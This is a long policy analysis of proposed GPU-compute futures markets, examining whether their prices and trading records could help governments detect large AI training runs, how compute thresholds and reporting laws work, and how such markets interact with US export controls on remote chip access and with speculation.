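Compute rents also move a great deal for other reasons. *另类数据拉响警报*, by 许, reports that Ornn's B200 price fell from $6.11 on 30 May 2026 to $4.22 on 21 June, or about 1.7% a day. When rents are moving that fast, a 2% change caused by a rule would be hard to detect. Futures for distant months should fluctuate less than spot rents, but they may go days without a trade.

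The effects of policy are easier to infer from carbon prices than from compute prices. The EU sets the supply of carbon allowances, every allowance is the same, and companies must report their emissions, so a policy announcement directly affects the good that traders buy. Most AI rules would affect compute rental prices only indirectly. Price changes could still help officials assess the largest rules, especially if the same type of rule came up several times and they could average the reactions. The changes would measure what a rule costs buyers and sellers of compute, but officials would still have to judge its safety benefits some other way.

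### Looking for hidden demand

A more ambitious idea is to use prices to look for developers training large models in secret. Such training takes chips off the market, so chip rents should rise for no visible reason. An official could predict rents from chip deliveries, known customers and model releases, and investigate when actual rents were much higher than predicted.

A single secret training run would probably be too small to noticeably affect prices. Training with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, would take about 70 million H100-hours, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2.50 an hour, Bandi's lower estimate of the market's size would pay for about 20 million H100s running all year, and the secret run would use 0.15% of them. It could have a larger effect on the small on-demand market, but a developer that needed 29,000 chips for months would normally reserve them privately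 or buy them. A state project with a million chips might move prices, but its data centres and power supply would be easier to spot than the price change.

Ordinary events would also cause many false alarms. When H100 rents jumped in the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis pointed to publicly known causes, including new open models, fundraising by AI companies and growth in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a quarter. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* also found that H100 rents and use rose after open models came out. B200 rents then rose 68%, from $4.22 on 21 June to about $7.10 on 20 July. An alarm set for a 50% rise in a month would have gone off that summer, and investigators would have had to rule out every legitimate customer as the cause.

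The carbon market shows that traders can also overlook something large. In its first year, they had little information on how much companies were emitting, so the price gave little sign that governments had handed out too many allowances. When official figures revealed the surplus in April 2006, the price more than halved within weeks. Futures prices are also unlikely to reveal a secret project that is well hidden from traders.

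### New chips, energy costs and better algorithms

Even a correct forecast of rents can mislead officials about AI capability. Xing's model of the supply of AI tokens separates the reasons. For a given investment, supply rises with hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency and falls with the cost of energy. The cost of producing one more token is therefore

cost = energy price ÷ (hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency)

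New chips make it hard to compare rents over time. The *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* says each generation does two to three times as much work per unit of power as the last, and that an older chip becomes uneconomic for frontier work within 18 to 36 months. But it attributes much of the H100's earlier fall in rent to oversupply, so regulators can't assume that a falling price reflects obsolescence alone. Rents for two closely related chips can also move in opposite directions. EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November 2026, the B200's implied rent rose 4.7% while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7%.

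Electricity prices have a smaller direct effect on rents. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would add only 11 cents to an hourly rent of $2.50. A long wait for a grid connection matters much more because it keeps whole data centres off the market.

Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem for compute governance, since it can make a dangerous capability cheaper without lowering rents. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computation. If an H100 still rents for $2.50 an hour, work that used to cost $2.50 now costs the equivalent of

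$2.50 ÷ 6 = $0.42

Even if the rent doubled to $5, the same capability would cost 83 cents, a third of what it cost before. An official who saw only the doubled rent would conclude that powerful AI was getting harder to afford. At the old rent, the $17.5 million training run would cost about $2.9 million. It would use 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, no longer enough to reach the EU's threshold.

Efficiency gains could raise or lower the rent on chips. If customers need fewer chips for the same work, a neocloud may have to charge less. But Galaxy observes that companies are spending the savings from cheaper models on more tokens, which keeps demand for chips growing even without bigger budgets.

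Futures on tokens, which the CFTC has raised as a possibility, could help separate the two effects. Xing estimates that the price of a million output tokens at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fell from about $60 in early 2023 to under $1.50 in early 2025. If traders expected token prices to fall by 80% for a model of the same quality while GPU rents stayed the same, officials could infer roughly a fivefold gain in tokens per GPU-hour, less any part that came from providers cutting their profit margins. This would measure efficiency only in running models, and the computation needed to train them could fall at a quite different rate.

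## Whether market records would reveal large training runs

A futures market produces confidential records, some of which name individual firms. If CME lists its GPU contracts, the CFTC will know each day who holds a large position in them. A government trying to find out who is training powerful AI could still miss some developers, because the records would show who has bet on chip rental prices, and a developer can train a very large model without making such a bet.

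### What the two kinds of regulator need

A compute regulator needs to know who controls a large number of chips, where those chips are and what they are computing. Futures regulators collect information about contracts instead, because they need to find out whether anyone could corner or distort a market.

The most detailed routine record is the large-trader report, whose format the CFTC modernised in *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024). Brokers and clearing firms report the daily positions of every account that reaches a set threshold. For commodities without their own threshold, it is 25 contracts. In CME's H100 future, 25 contracts would cover about $46,000 of rent at $2.50 an hour. For each reportable account, the broker also files Form 102, which gives the name, address and occupation of the trader behind it. The CFTC combines the two filings to calculate each trader's total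 position across brokers.

Anyone with a reportable position must also keep records of their dealings in the underlying commodity and give them to the CFTC on request. For a developer with a reportable position in GPU futures, those records would include its chip rentals.

The public sees much less. Every week the CFTC publishes the *Commitments of Traders* report, which gives total positions for each type of trader without naming anyone. It covers only markets where at least 20 traders hold reportable positions, so a new compute contract might not appear for some time.

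| What a compute regulator needs | Nearest market record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chips | Large-trader reports and Form 102 | Owners and renters who don't trade futures |
| How many chips they control | Number of contracts held | Any link between contracts and chips |
| Where the chips are | Regional details in some index data | The building, and often the customer |
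| What the chips are computing | None | Whether the work is training at all |

### A run of 10²⁶ operations in chips and contracts

California and New York set their training thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. To find out how much chip time that takes, divide by the useful work one chip does in an hour:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large, well-run cluster. At that rate, each chip does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, and the run takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 32,500 chips running for 90 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost $175 million. Since a CME contract covers 730 GPU-hours, hedging the whole run would take about 96,000 contracts.

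Meta's published figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model offer a check on the method. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and about 31 million H100-hours, while the formula gives 27 million. It is accurate enough for planning, but the result changes a good deal with the chip, the number format and the utilisation:

| Run | GPU-hours | Chips for 90 days | CME-sized contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶, H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 70 million | 32,500 | 96,000 |
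| 10²⁶, H100, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 94 million | 43,300 | 128,000 |
| 10²⁶, H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 35 million | 16,200 | 48,000 |
| 10²⁶, B200, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 31 million | 14,300 | 42,000 |
| 10²⁵, H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 7 million | 3,250 | 9,600 |

Even a perfect record of chip time would therefore leave some doubt about whether a developer had crossed the American threshold. A developer that used 50 million H100-hours could have performed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, or 1.4 × 10²⁶, well above it.

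A position of 96,000 contracts would be almost 4,000 times the default reporting level, so the CFTC would notice it immediately. That might be months before the training run, because a developer that planned to train in June could buy its hedge in January. Few other sources would give a government that much warning. Exchanges also generally require a firm that wants to exceed a position limit to hedge its business to describe that business. A developer's application might state how many chips it expected to rent and when, and an official would learn more from that than from the position itself.

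### Chips without contracts, and contracts without chips

The developers most likely to carry out a large training run have little reason to hedge its cost with futures, because they mostly own their chips or have already fixed the price in long private contracts. A laboratory could therefore use 70 million GPU-hours without holding any futures contracts.

If a developer did trade futures, its position could be hard to interpret. A laboratory that rents chips would buy futures to protect itself against higher prices, while one with spare chips to rent out might sell futures. A developer could also buy protection from a bank through a private swap. If the bank covered its risk with futures, the large-trader report would list the bank. American rules also require firms to report swaps with identifiers for both parties, so the CFTC could trace the developer by combining the two sets of records.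 A developer that used the perpetual futures in Bermuda would be harder to trace.

A hedge fund that expects chip rents to rise could also buy 96,000 contracts, but because they settle in cash, the contracts would never give it access to a chip. Its position would look the same as the developer's in the CFTC's files until somebody checked what each firm does. A cash-settled position is therefore no evidence of computing capacity. A government that used large positions to choose which firms to investigate would probably spend most of its time on banks and funds.

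### Data from the companies that rent out chips

Rental records would be much more useful than futures positions. The CFTC has asked about information-sharing arrangements that would cover every trading venue and chip provider whose rentals or posted rates feed a settlement index. Exchanges could get some rental records through these arrangements.

The best argument that a futures market would help governments monitor AI training is that an exchange would need detailed records of chip rentals. To catch two related firms renting chips to each other at an inflated price, it has to know the customer, the number of chips, the hours and the price. A compute regulator wants nearly all of the same facts, and no American rule currently makes providers report them. A rental of 32,500 H100s for 90 days would be easy to spot in such records.

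Which training runs market records would reveal depends on the index. CME's on-demand indices would miss a run on 32,500 chips, because a developer would reserve that many by private contract. If an index uses posted rates, there may be no customer to identify. Compute Desk's index uses longer contracts at independent neoclouds, so data shared for its futures could reveal a mid-sized laboratory renting a cluster for a year. Hyperscalers that supply no data to an index would share nothing, and neither would a laboratory that uses its own data centre.

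The CFTC asks whether it is technologically, operationally and legally feasible for exchanges to carry out the surveillance it has in mind. Sidley adds that private pricing, concentrated supply and open questions about sharing information may make it harder for an exchange to monitor settlement prices adequately.

Bitcoin futures showed how such arrangements can go wrong. CME launched its contract in December 2017 and settled it on prices from four cryptocurrency exchanges. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, when CME asked the exchanges for trading data after the first contract expired, several refused because they considered the request intrusive. They eventually supplied some data after CME narrowed its request to a few hours of trading and a few traders. The CFTC then issued subpoenas. A few hours of data around a settlement may be enough to catch a manipulator, but a compute regulator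 would need months of records.

A clear duty to share data, agreed before trading begins, would avoid that dispute but might drive providers away. After the interest-rate scandals, when banks faced more legal risk for contributing to benchmarks, the panel for Euribor, a euro-area interest-rate benchmark, shrank from more than 40 banks to about 20. Neoclouds could likewise stop supplying prices if doing so meant disclosing their customers. The providers with the most secretive customers would have the strongest reason to leave, and they hold the records a compute regulator would most want.

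### Which agencies could see the records

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs American futures markets, bars the CFTC from publishing information that would reveal a particular person's positions, transactions, trade secrets or customers. The CFTC may share such information with another federal agency that requests it while acting within its own jurisdiction, but that agency must keep it confidential except in legal proceedings. State and foreign agencies can make requests under similar conditions.

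The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, could therefore lawfully ask the CFTC for the names of large traders in H100 futures. The European Commission could also ask, in connection with its own rules for AI models, if the CFTC were first satisfied that the information would stay confidential. But an agency's request must relate to its own responsibilities, so a general interest in AI isn't enough. Since President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, it has been harder to say which federal agency is responsible for looking for large training runs.

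The CFTC can share only the data it has. It receives large-trader reports every day, but rental data would normally stay with the index company or the exchange until the CFTC asked for it. Routine sharing for AI oversight would probably need a new agreement between agencies, and perhaps a new law.

Routine sharing could also shrink the market that produces the data. Traders accept reporting partly because they trust the CFTC not to reveal their plans. If a developer knew that hedging would draw an AI regulator's attention, it could stop hedging or trade offshore. The market would then lose some of the commercial buyers it needs most, and the regulator would no longer have records of their trades.

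### The CFTC's reach over technology firms

Former CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson told Transformer that the agency oversees the financial side of an exchange, such as whether the exchange has enough capital to survive large price swings. She says the agency has no authority to supervise technology firms, and it can't police what technology executives say to promote their products.

Johnson is right about day-to-day supervision, but the CFTC still has considerable power over these firms if they tamper with prices. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits manipulating the price of any commodity in interstate commerce, including in the spot market. It also prohibits knowingly sending false market reports that tend to affect a commodity's price. The Act's definition of a commodity includes services in which people trade futures, so listing a GPU contract would strengthen the CFTC's case for policing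 the underlying rental market.

The CFTC used these powers against energy companies in the early 2000s. Traders at Dynegy, El Paso and other firms had reported false natural gas trades to the publications that compiled price indices, and the CFTC collected roughly $300 million in penalties. A neocloud that reported fake GPU rentals could face similar charges, and investigators could subpoena its contracts and customer records.

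The CFTC opens such an investigation when it suspects that prices have been manipulated. A laboratory that secretly trained a dangerous model on its own chips, without using the rental market, would give the agency no reason to investigate. Its anti-manipulation powers could help make a price index more reliable, but they don't give it a general power to inspect data centres.

### Reporting duties, cloud reports and location checks

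Legislators have already found a more direct way to learn about large models, which is to require developers to report them.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report when releasing a new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; publish a safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
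| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Broadly similar to California's, with 72 hours to report a safety incident |

Only the EU law requires a notice triggered by the training itself. California's law mostly covers what a developer publishes and which incidents it reports, so officials may first hear of a model when the company releases it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would add regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators.

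All three laws rely on developers to calculate their own totals. The European Commission's guidelines let them use the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation, which are the quantities in the formula above. An auditor could check the first two against rental invoices or a data centre's logs, but not against futures positions, which don't record chip use.

The United States briefly had a federal version. President Biden's order covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A cluster of 32,500 H100s would have fallen below the cluster limit, but a 90-day training run on it would have reached the training limit. With both limits, the government depended less on a single measure.

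Cloud companies could also report large training jobs. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers tell it when foreign customers trained certain large models. A provider already knows which account is paying, how many chips it uses and for how long, and where the chips are. It can often distinguish training from other work by the traffic between chips, without reading the customer's data. These reports would fit well with know-your-customer checks, but they wouldn't cover developers that own their chips.

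Location checks could cover privately owned chips too. In one design, a chip answers a signed message from a server in a known place, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip isn't where its owner says, but not what the chip is computing.

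Officials need information from inside a company to learn what its chips are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how they divide their compute among activities. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor such figures. The scheme, designed by one of the companies it would cover, is voluntary, so it would reveal nothing about a laboratory that refused to join. But officials would learn much more from it about the purpose of a participating laboratory's training runs than they could from any exchange.

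### Capable models below the threshold

All these methods become less useful if developers can build powerful models with modest amounts of compute. For several years, the most capable models generally came from the largest training runs. Caputo (2025) explains that this helped regulators because they could track the scarce chips and energy a run required, and could predict roughly what the model would be able to do by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training.

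The relationship has since weakened. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), AI-written data, and later training in reasoning. Epoch AI says these methods can use a lot of compute and make models more capable, yet the rules often don't count that compute in the total.

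In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

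McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models if lawmakers used nothing else. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic is fairly credible in asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, but outsiders can't compare its efficiency with that of rivals that keep their figures secret.

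The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements to slow AI. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the totals include later stages of training and worries that developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on clusters nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He guesses that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. That would require 32,500 H100s running for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. Another threefold gain in efficiency would cut the number of H100s to about 11,000.

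Lowering the threshold catches more of the capable models, but also many others. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models officials should hear about and examine more closely. On that view, a long list is tolerable if someone has the staff to review it.

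A lower threshold would make market records even less useful for finding training runs. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. Hedging it would take 9,600 CME contracts, fewer than the 12,000 a neocloud would hold to protect a year's rental income from 1,000 chips. Rental records would have a similar problem, because a company with a popular chatbot could rent 3,250 chips for three months to answer its users' questions.

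## Whether compute futures would make export controls easier to evade

A government that can't tell what a cluster of chips is computing can still try to control who uses it. The United States does this with export controls, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. The worry is that a liquid futures market would let a restricted company get chip time from sellers who never check who it is.

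### The rules on selling and renting chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, and has tightened them several times since October 2022. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS grants some licences. Under conditions it published in the Federal Register in January 2026, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. The recipient must also check its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

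BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East could therefore rent chips to Chinese companies that couldn't import them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes how a line of business grew up around these rentals.

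BIS narrowed the gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give a restricted company "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that share workloads. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that gives

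989 × 16 = 15,824

so the limit is about 758 H100s, or roughly 330 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's training threshold. A data centre can therefore need a licence for a customer that is far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the limit, its operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. BIS now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent are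 exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

The rental itself still isn't an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position without fully abandoning it, and Congress may go further. The House passed the bill printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly and punish violations. Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a companion bill, which was still awaiting a Senate vote in late July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

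A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Export controls could also become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three measures aimed at China to that bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

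### Cash settlement

Suppose an AI developer in China buys 1,000 contracts on CME's terms at $2.50 and the index settles at $3.50. The developer receives $730,000 but no chip time. To get computing power, it still has to find a data centre willing to rent to it, and the licensing rules for that data centre are unchanged. The November rule doesn't cover the futures contract, because US export law controls goods, software and technology, and a cash payment linked to their price is none of these.

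A large Chinese technology firm can usually pay for chips but can't get permission to use them, so a profit on GPU futures would help it no more than the same profit on oil futures.

### Contracts that deliver chip time

A physically settled contract, by contrast, requires someone to receive the computing time. Cahill describes the unit for sale as a slice of time on a defined chip, at a defined location and service level. If enough slices from a foreign data centre go to restricted companies, the operator needs a licence.

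The most developed plan comes from Architect, which has applied for approval to launch an American exchange. In July 2026, Architect and Compute Desk launched ComputeConnect, a network meant to let the exchange's customers convert futures positions into GPU capacity (Markets Media, 2026). It uses an old commodity-market technique called an exchange for physical. Suppose a startup has bought 100 futures at $2.50 an hour, a neocloud has sold 100 at the same price, and the price has since risen to $3.00. The two privately agree to close their futures against each other at $3.00, and the neocloud rents the startup 100 chips for the month at that price. The startup made 50 cents an hour on its futures, so it effectively pays $2.50 an hour for the chips.

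In this arrangement the neocloud chooses its customer and can check the company before it agrees. With ordinary physical delivery, the clearing house typically assigns a buyer to each seller when the contract expires, and the seller has no say. A wheat farmer has little reason to care who gets the wheat, but a neocloud could be obliged to serve a company it is legally barred from serving, unless the exchange had checked the buyer first.

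Delivery may stay rare for some time. Markets Media quotes a blogger, MoonRunner, who argues that the whole plan depends on a working delivery mechanism and that suppliers and traders have to join at about the same time. Even in mature commodity markets, traders close most contracts before delivery.

### Resale of reserved capacity

Resold reservations are harder to control than either kind of futures contract. Suppose the operator of a foreign data centre rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company for a year. The company's project ends early, so it sells the remaining months to a broker. The broker sells them to a smaller cloud firm, which resells them to the final user. The operator checked the AI company but may know nothing about the final user.

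The November rule formally covers this case, because it applies to indirect access and requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. But the licence duty depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider can't protect itself by never asking. A provider that asks and gets a false answer has a better defence, but the restricted user still has access to the chips. If each of three intermediaries passes on accurate details nine times in ten, the data centre gets an accurate account only 73% of the time (0.9³).

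Someone also has to add up how much computing power restricted companies receive. Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggest that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites by 19 January 2027.

Hyperbolic already resells idle GPUs, and chip smugglers already operate without a derivatives exchange, so futures wouldn't create the resale market. But they would probably help it grow. A broker that buys three months of reserved capacity loses money if rents fall before it finds a customer, and a futures contract would let it insure against that loss. Standard terms drafted for futures would also make reservations easier to resell.

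People also resell the chips themselves. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July 2026. It tests the machines and matches buyers with sellers, who negotiate the price and handle delivery. A used H100 needs the same export licence as a new one, but its seller could easily be a small firm with no compliance staff.

### What brokers and cloud providers have to check

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, already requires futures brokers to verify who their customers are, identify the people behind companies and report suspicious transactions. Brokers also screen names against the Treasury's sanctions lists. A data centre needs rather different information to comply with the November rule.

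| | Broker, under anti-money-laundering law | Data centre, under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership | People who own 25% or more, and one person in control | Any ownership or control from a restricted country, and the ultimate parent's headquarters |
| Source of the money | Yes, if something looks suspicious | No |
| Amount of computing power | No | Yes |
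| Purpose of the computing | No | Only to see whether the recommender exemption applies |
| Other users of the chips | No | Yes, because indirect access counts |

Suppose a company in Singapore opens a futures account. Its parent is a listed firm in Shanghai with thousands of shareholders, none of whom owns 25%. The broker can properly accept the account if it verifies the Singapore company, records one senior manager, finds no match on the sanctions lists and sees nothing odd about the money. Yet a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence before it gave the same company 1,000 H100s. Even a firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List may be able to open a brokerage account, because that list restricts exports to a company rather than payments. An exchange that treated a broker's approval as permission to deliver chip time would therefore be relying on a check that doesn't cover export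 controls.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, much as banks do. The proposal also would have required reports on large training jobs. The identity checks alone would not have shown what a customer did with the chips after buying time on them.

The CFTC's questions on money laundering and on a "geopolitically sensitive commodity" dealt only with the financial side of the market, not with who ends up using the chips. It asked what difficulties brokers might face in setting up anti-money-laundering programmes, and whether customers need different warnings about a contract on compute than about one on oil. The second question is about protecting traders. For example, if a new export rule cut rents by 30 cents overnight, someone who had bought ten CME contracts would lose $2,190.

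In *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, Herman (2026) proposes combining the two checks. The paper considers whether an investment fund could lawfully base its strategy on GPUs. Herman finds that a registered American fund can't hold mainly physical chips, because the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires it to invest mainly in securities. It could instead hold shares in companies that operate compute, or notes that pay out part of those companies' revenue. A commodity pool, a fund that trades derivatives, could hold compute futures.

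Herman examines such a fund under four sets of rules. The first governs investment funds, and the second separates securities from commodities. The third prohibits manipulation, and Herman lists seven schemes that are likely in a thinly traded GPU market. The fourth combines anti-money-laundering law with export controls, because a GPU fund's assets are also controlled technology. Herman's proposals include joint oversight by the CFTC and the securities regulator, modified custody rules, and customer checks tied to screening of what the chips will be used for.

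End-use screening makes sense for a fund that owns chips or can demand chip time. It would add cost and achieve nothing for a fund that holds only cash-settled futures, because its investors have no chips to use. The duty to screen should depend on whether the customer has a right to receive computing power.

The Treasury is well placed to connect the two systems. It administers the Bank Secrecy Act and, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) There is a precedent for using financial records this way. In 2023, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau and BIS asked banks to mark suspected export-control evasion with a standard phrase in their suspicious-activity reports.

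### Hedging the cost of compute abroad

A cash-settled future could still help a restricted company indirectly, by making its costs abroad more predictable. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from a data centre in the Gulf that has no other restricted customers, so the site stays below the November rule's limit. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, a year's rent is $15.3 million, and a one-dollar increase in the hourly price would add $6.1 million. Futures could cover much of that increase, which might make it easier for the developer to borrow.

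The hedge would be least reliable when export controls tighten. Fewer chips would be available to restricted companies, so their rents would rise. The capacity they had to give up would go to everyone else and push the general index down. Suppose the developer pays $3.00 an hour and has bought futures at $2.50. If a new restriction raises its rent to $4.00 and lowers the index to $2.30, it pays $1.00 more for each hour and loses another 20 cents on the futures.

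A foreign data centre might gain more from hedging than its restricted customers would, because its lenders want protection against falling rents. But if most of its customers are Chinese, its biggest risk is now that BIS refuses the licence, and a future on rents doesn't pay out when that happens. Its lenders also face a legal risk, because American export rules forbid anyone to finance a controlled chip knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Hedging probably helps data centres with lawful customers more than those that depend on restricted ones.

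The perpetual futures already trading in Bermuda make it harder for American officials to identify traders, but they don't make chips easier to get. A licensed offshore exchange has its own customer checks, while some crypto platforms identify a trader only by a digital wallet. A sanctioned company might therefore hedge offshore when no American broker would take its business. But perpetuals have no delivery date, so the company would still need a data centre to get computing power.

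A token that its holder could exchange for chip time would be more troubling than a perpetual future. It could pass through many wallets before anyone had to identify themselves, and the last holder would have a claim on real computing power. The data centre would then have to check that holder's identity, since nobody would have done so earlier.

### Controls at delivery

An exchange can avoid these problems by settling in cash, as CME and ICE plan to do. NYMEX did this when it launched futures in 2007 for uranium, another commodity that governments watch closely. Holders of these futures never receive any uranium. Owners of physical uranium usually transfer it between accounts at a few licensed conversion plants.

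Exchanges that do want to deliver chip time could copy those plants by allowing delivery only at approved data centres and only to companies that had already passed an export check. Anyone else could trade but would have to close the position before the contract expired or accept cash when it did. Suppose a company buys 100 contracts at $2.50, fails the check, and the price settles at $3.00. It gets $36,500 in cash and no chip time. The seller keeps its capacity, and nobody has a financial reason to approve the buyer anyway.

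The London Metal Exchange has used its delivery rules to apply government restrictions. In April 2024, after Britain and the United States restricted newly produced Russian aluminium, copper and nickel, the exchange stopped accepting that metal into its warehouses. It could rely on documents showing where the metal came from, but it is harder to document who uses a chip, because the user can change after delivery.

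Compute does have a great advantage over metal here, because a data centre supplies chip time hour by hour and can stop at any moment, while a tonne of aluminium is hard to recall once it has left the warehouse. If the data centre discovers on day 10 of a 90-day rental that the user is a restricted company, it can still withhold the remaining 80 days.

Resold capacity would need a record that passes with the reservation from one owner to the next. It could list the chips, the site, the hours, every holder and the final user's ultimate parent. Brokers could trade the reservation freely, as long as the data centre gave nobody access until it had checked the final user. The data centre would then check the user itself rather than rely on three intermediaries. This wouldn't stop a company that lies about its owners or runs jobs for somebody else.

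Supporters of a regulated market can also argue that it would be easier to police than private deals. If five data centres each delivered 200 H100s to the same customer through private deals, each operator would know only about its own 200, and nobody would be in a position to add them up. An exchange that handled all five deliveries could report the total of 1,000 to BIS, which would have to decide whether the sites were linked.

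The weakness of this argument is that a restricted company will look for a private deal if the exchange asks hard questions. The exchange's records would then cover only the customers who posed no problem. BIS would therefore still need to enforce its rules at the data centre, which has to supply the chip time whether the customer found it through an exchange, a broker or a private contract.

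## Speculation, leverage and the financing of data centres

Export controls limit who may use a chip, but futures trading could also affect how many chips companies buy, what they charge for them, and who owns them after a default. Arguments about these effects often fail to distinguish between three claims, for which the evidence is quite different: that speculators push up rents, that leverage spreads losses, and that hedging speeds up building by making data centres cheaper to finance.

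### How speculation reaches the spot price

Speculators can raise the spot price of wheat by buying only futures. If their buying in June pushes September futures well above the spot price plus storage and interest, merchants will store wheat and sell futures. This leaves less wheat for sale in June, so the spot price rises too.

If this happens on a large scale, stocks have to grow. A higher price makes producers supply more and users buy less, and the surplus has to go somewhere. In simple form,

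monthly growth in stocks, as a share of monthly use = (a + b) × price rise

where a is the percentage by which supply grows, and b the percentage by which use shrinks, when the price rises by 1%. For oil both responses are small, so take 0.1 for each. If speculators held the price 20% too high, stocks would have to grow by 4% of consumption. The world used about 85 million barrels a day in 2008, so that would mean roughly 100 million extra barrels in storage every month.

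GPU-hours cannot be stored, so speculation in futures cannot raise current rents by encouraging people to hoard compute for later sale. When a fund buys cash-settled March futures on H100 rents in December, it does not reduce the number of H100s available to rent in December.

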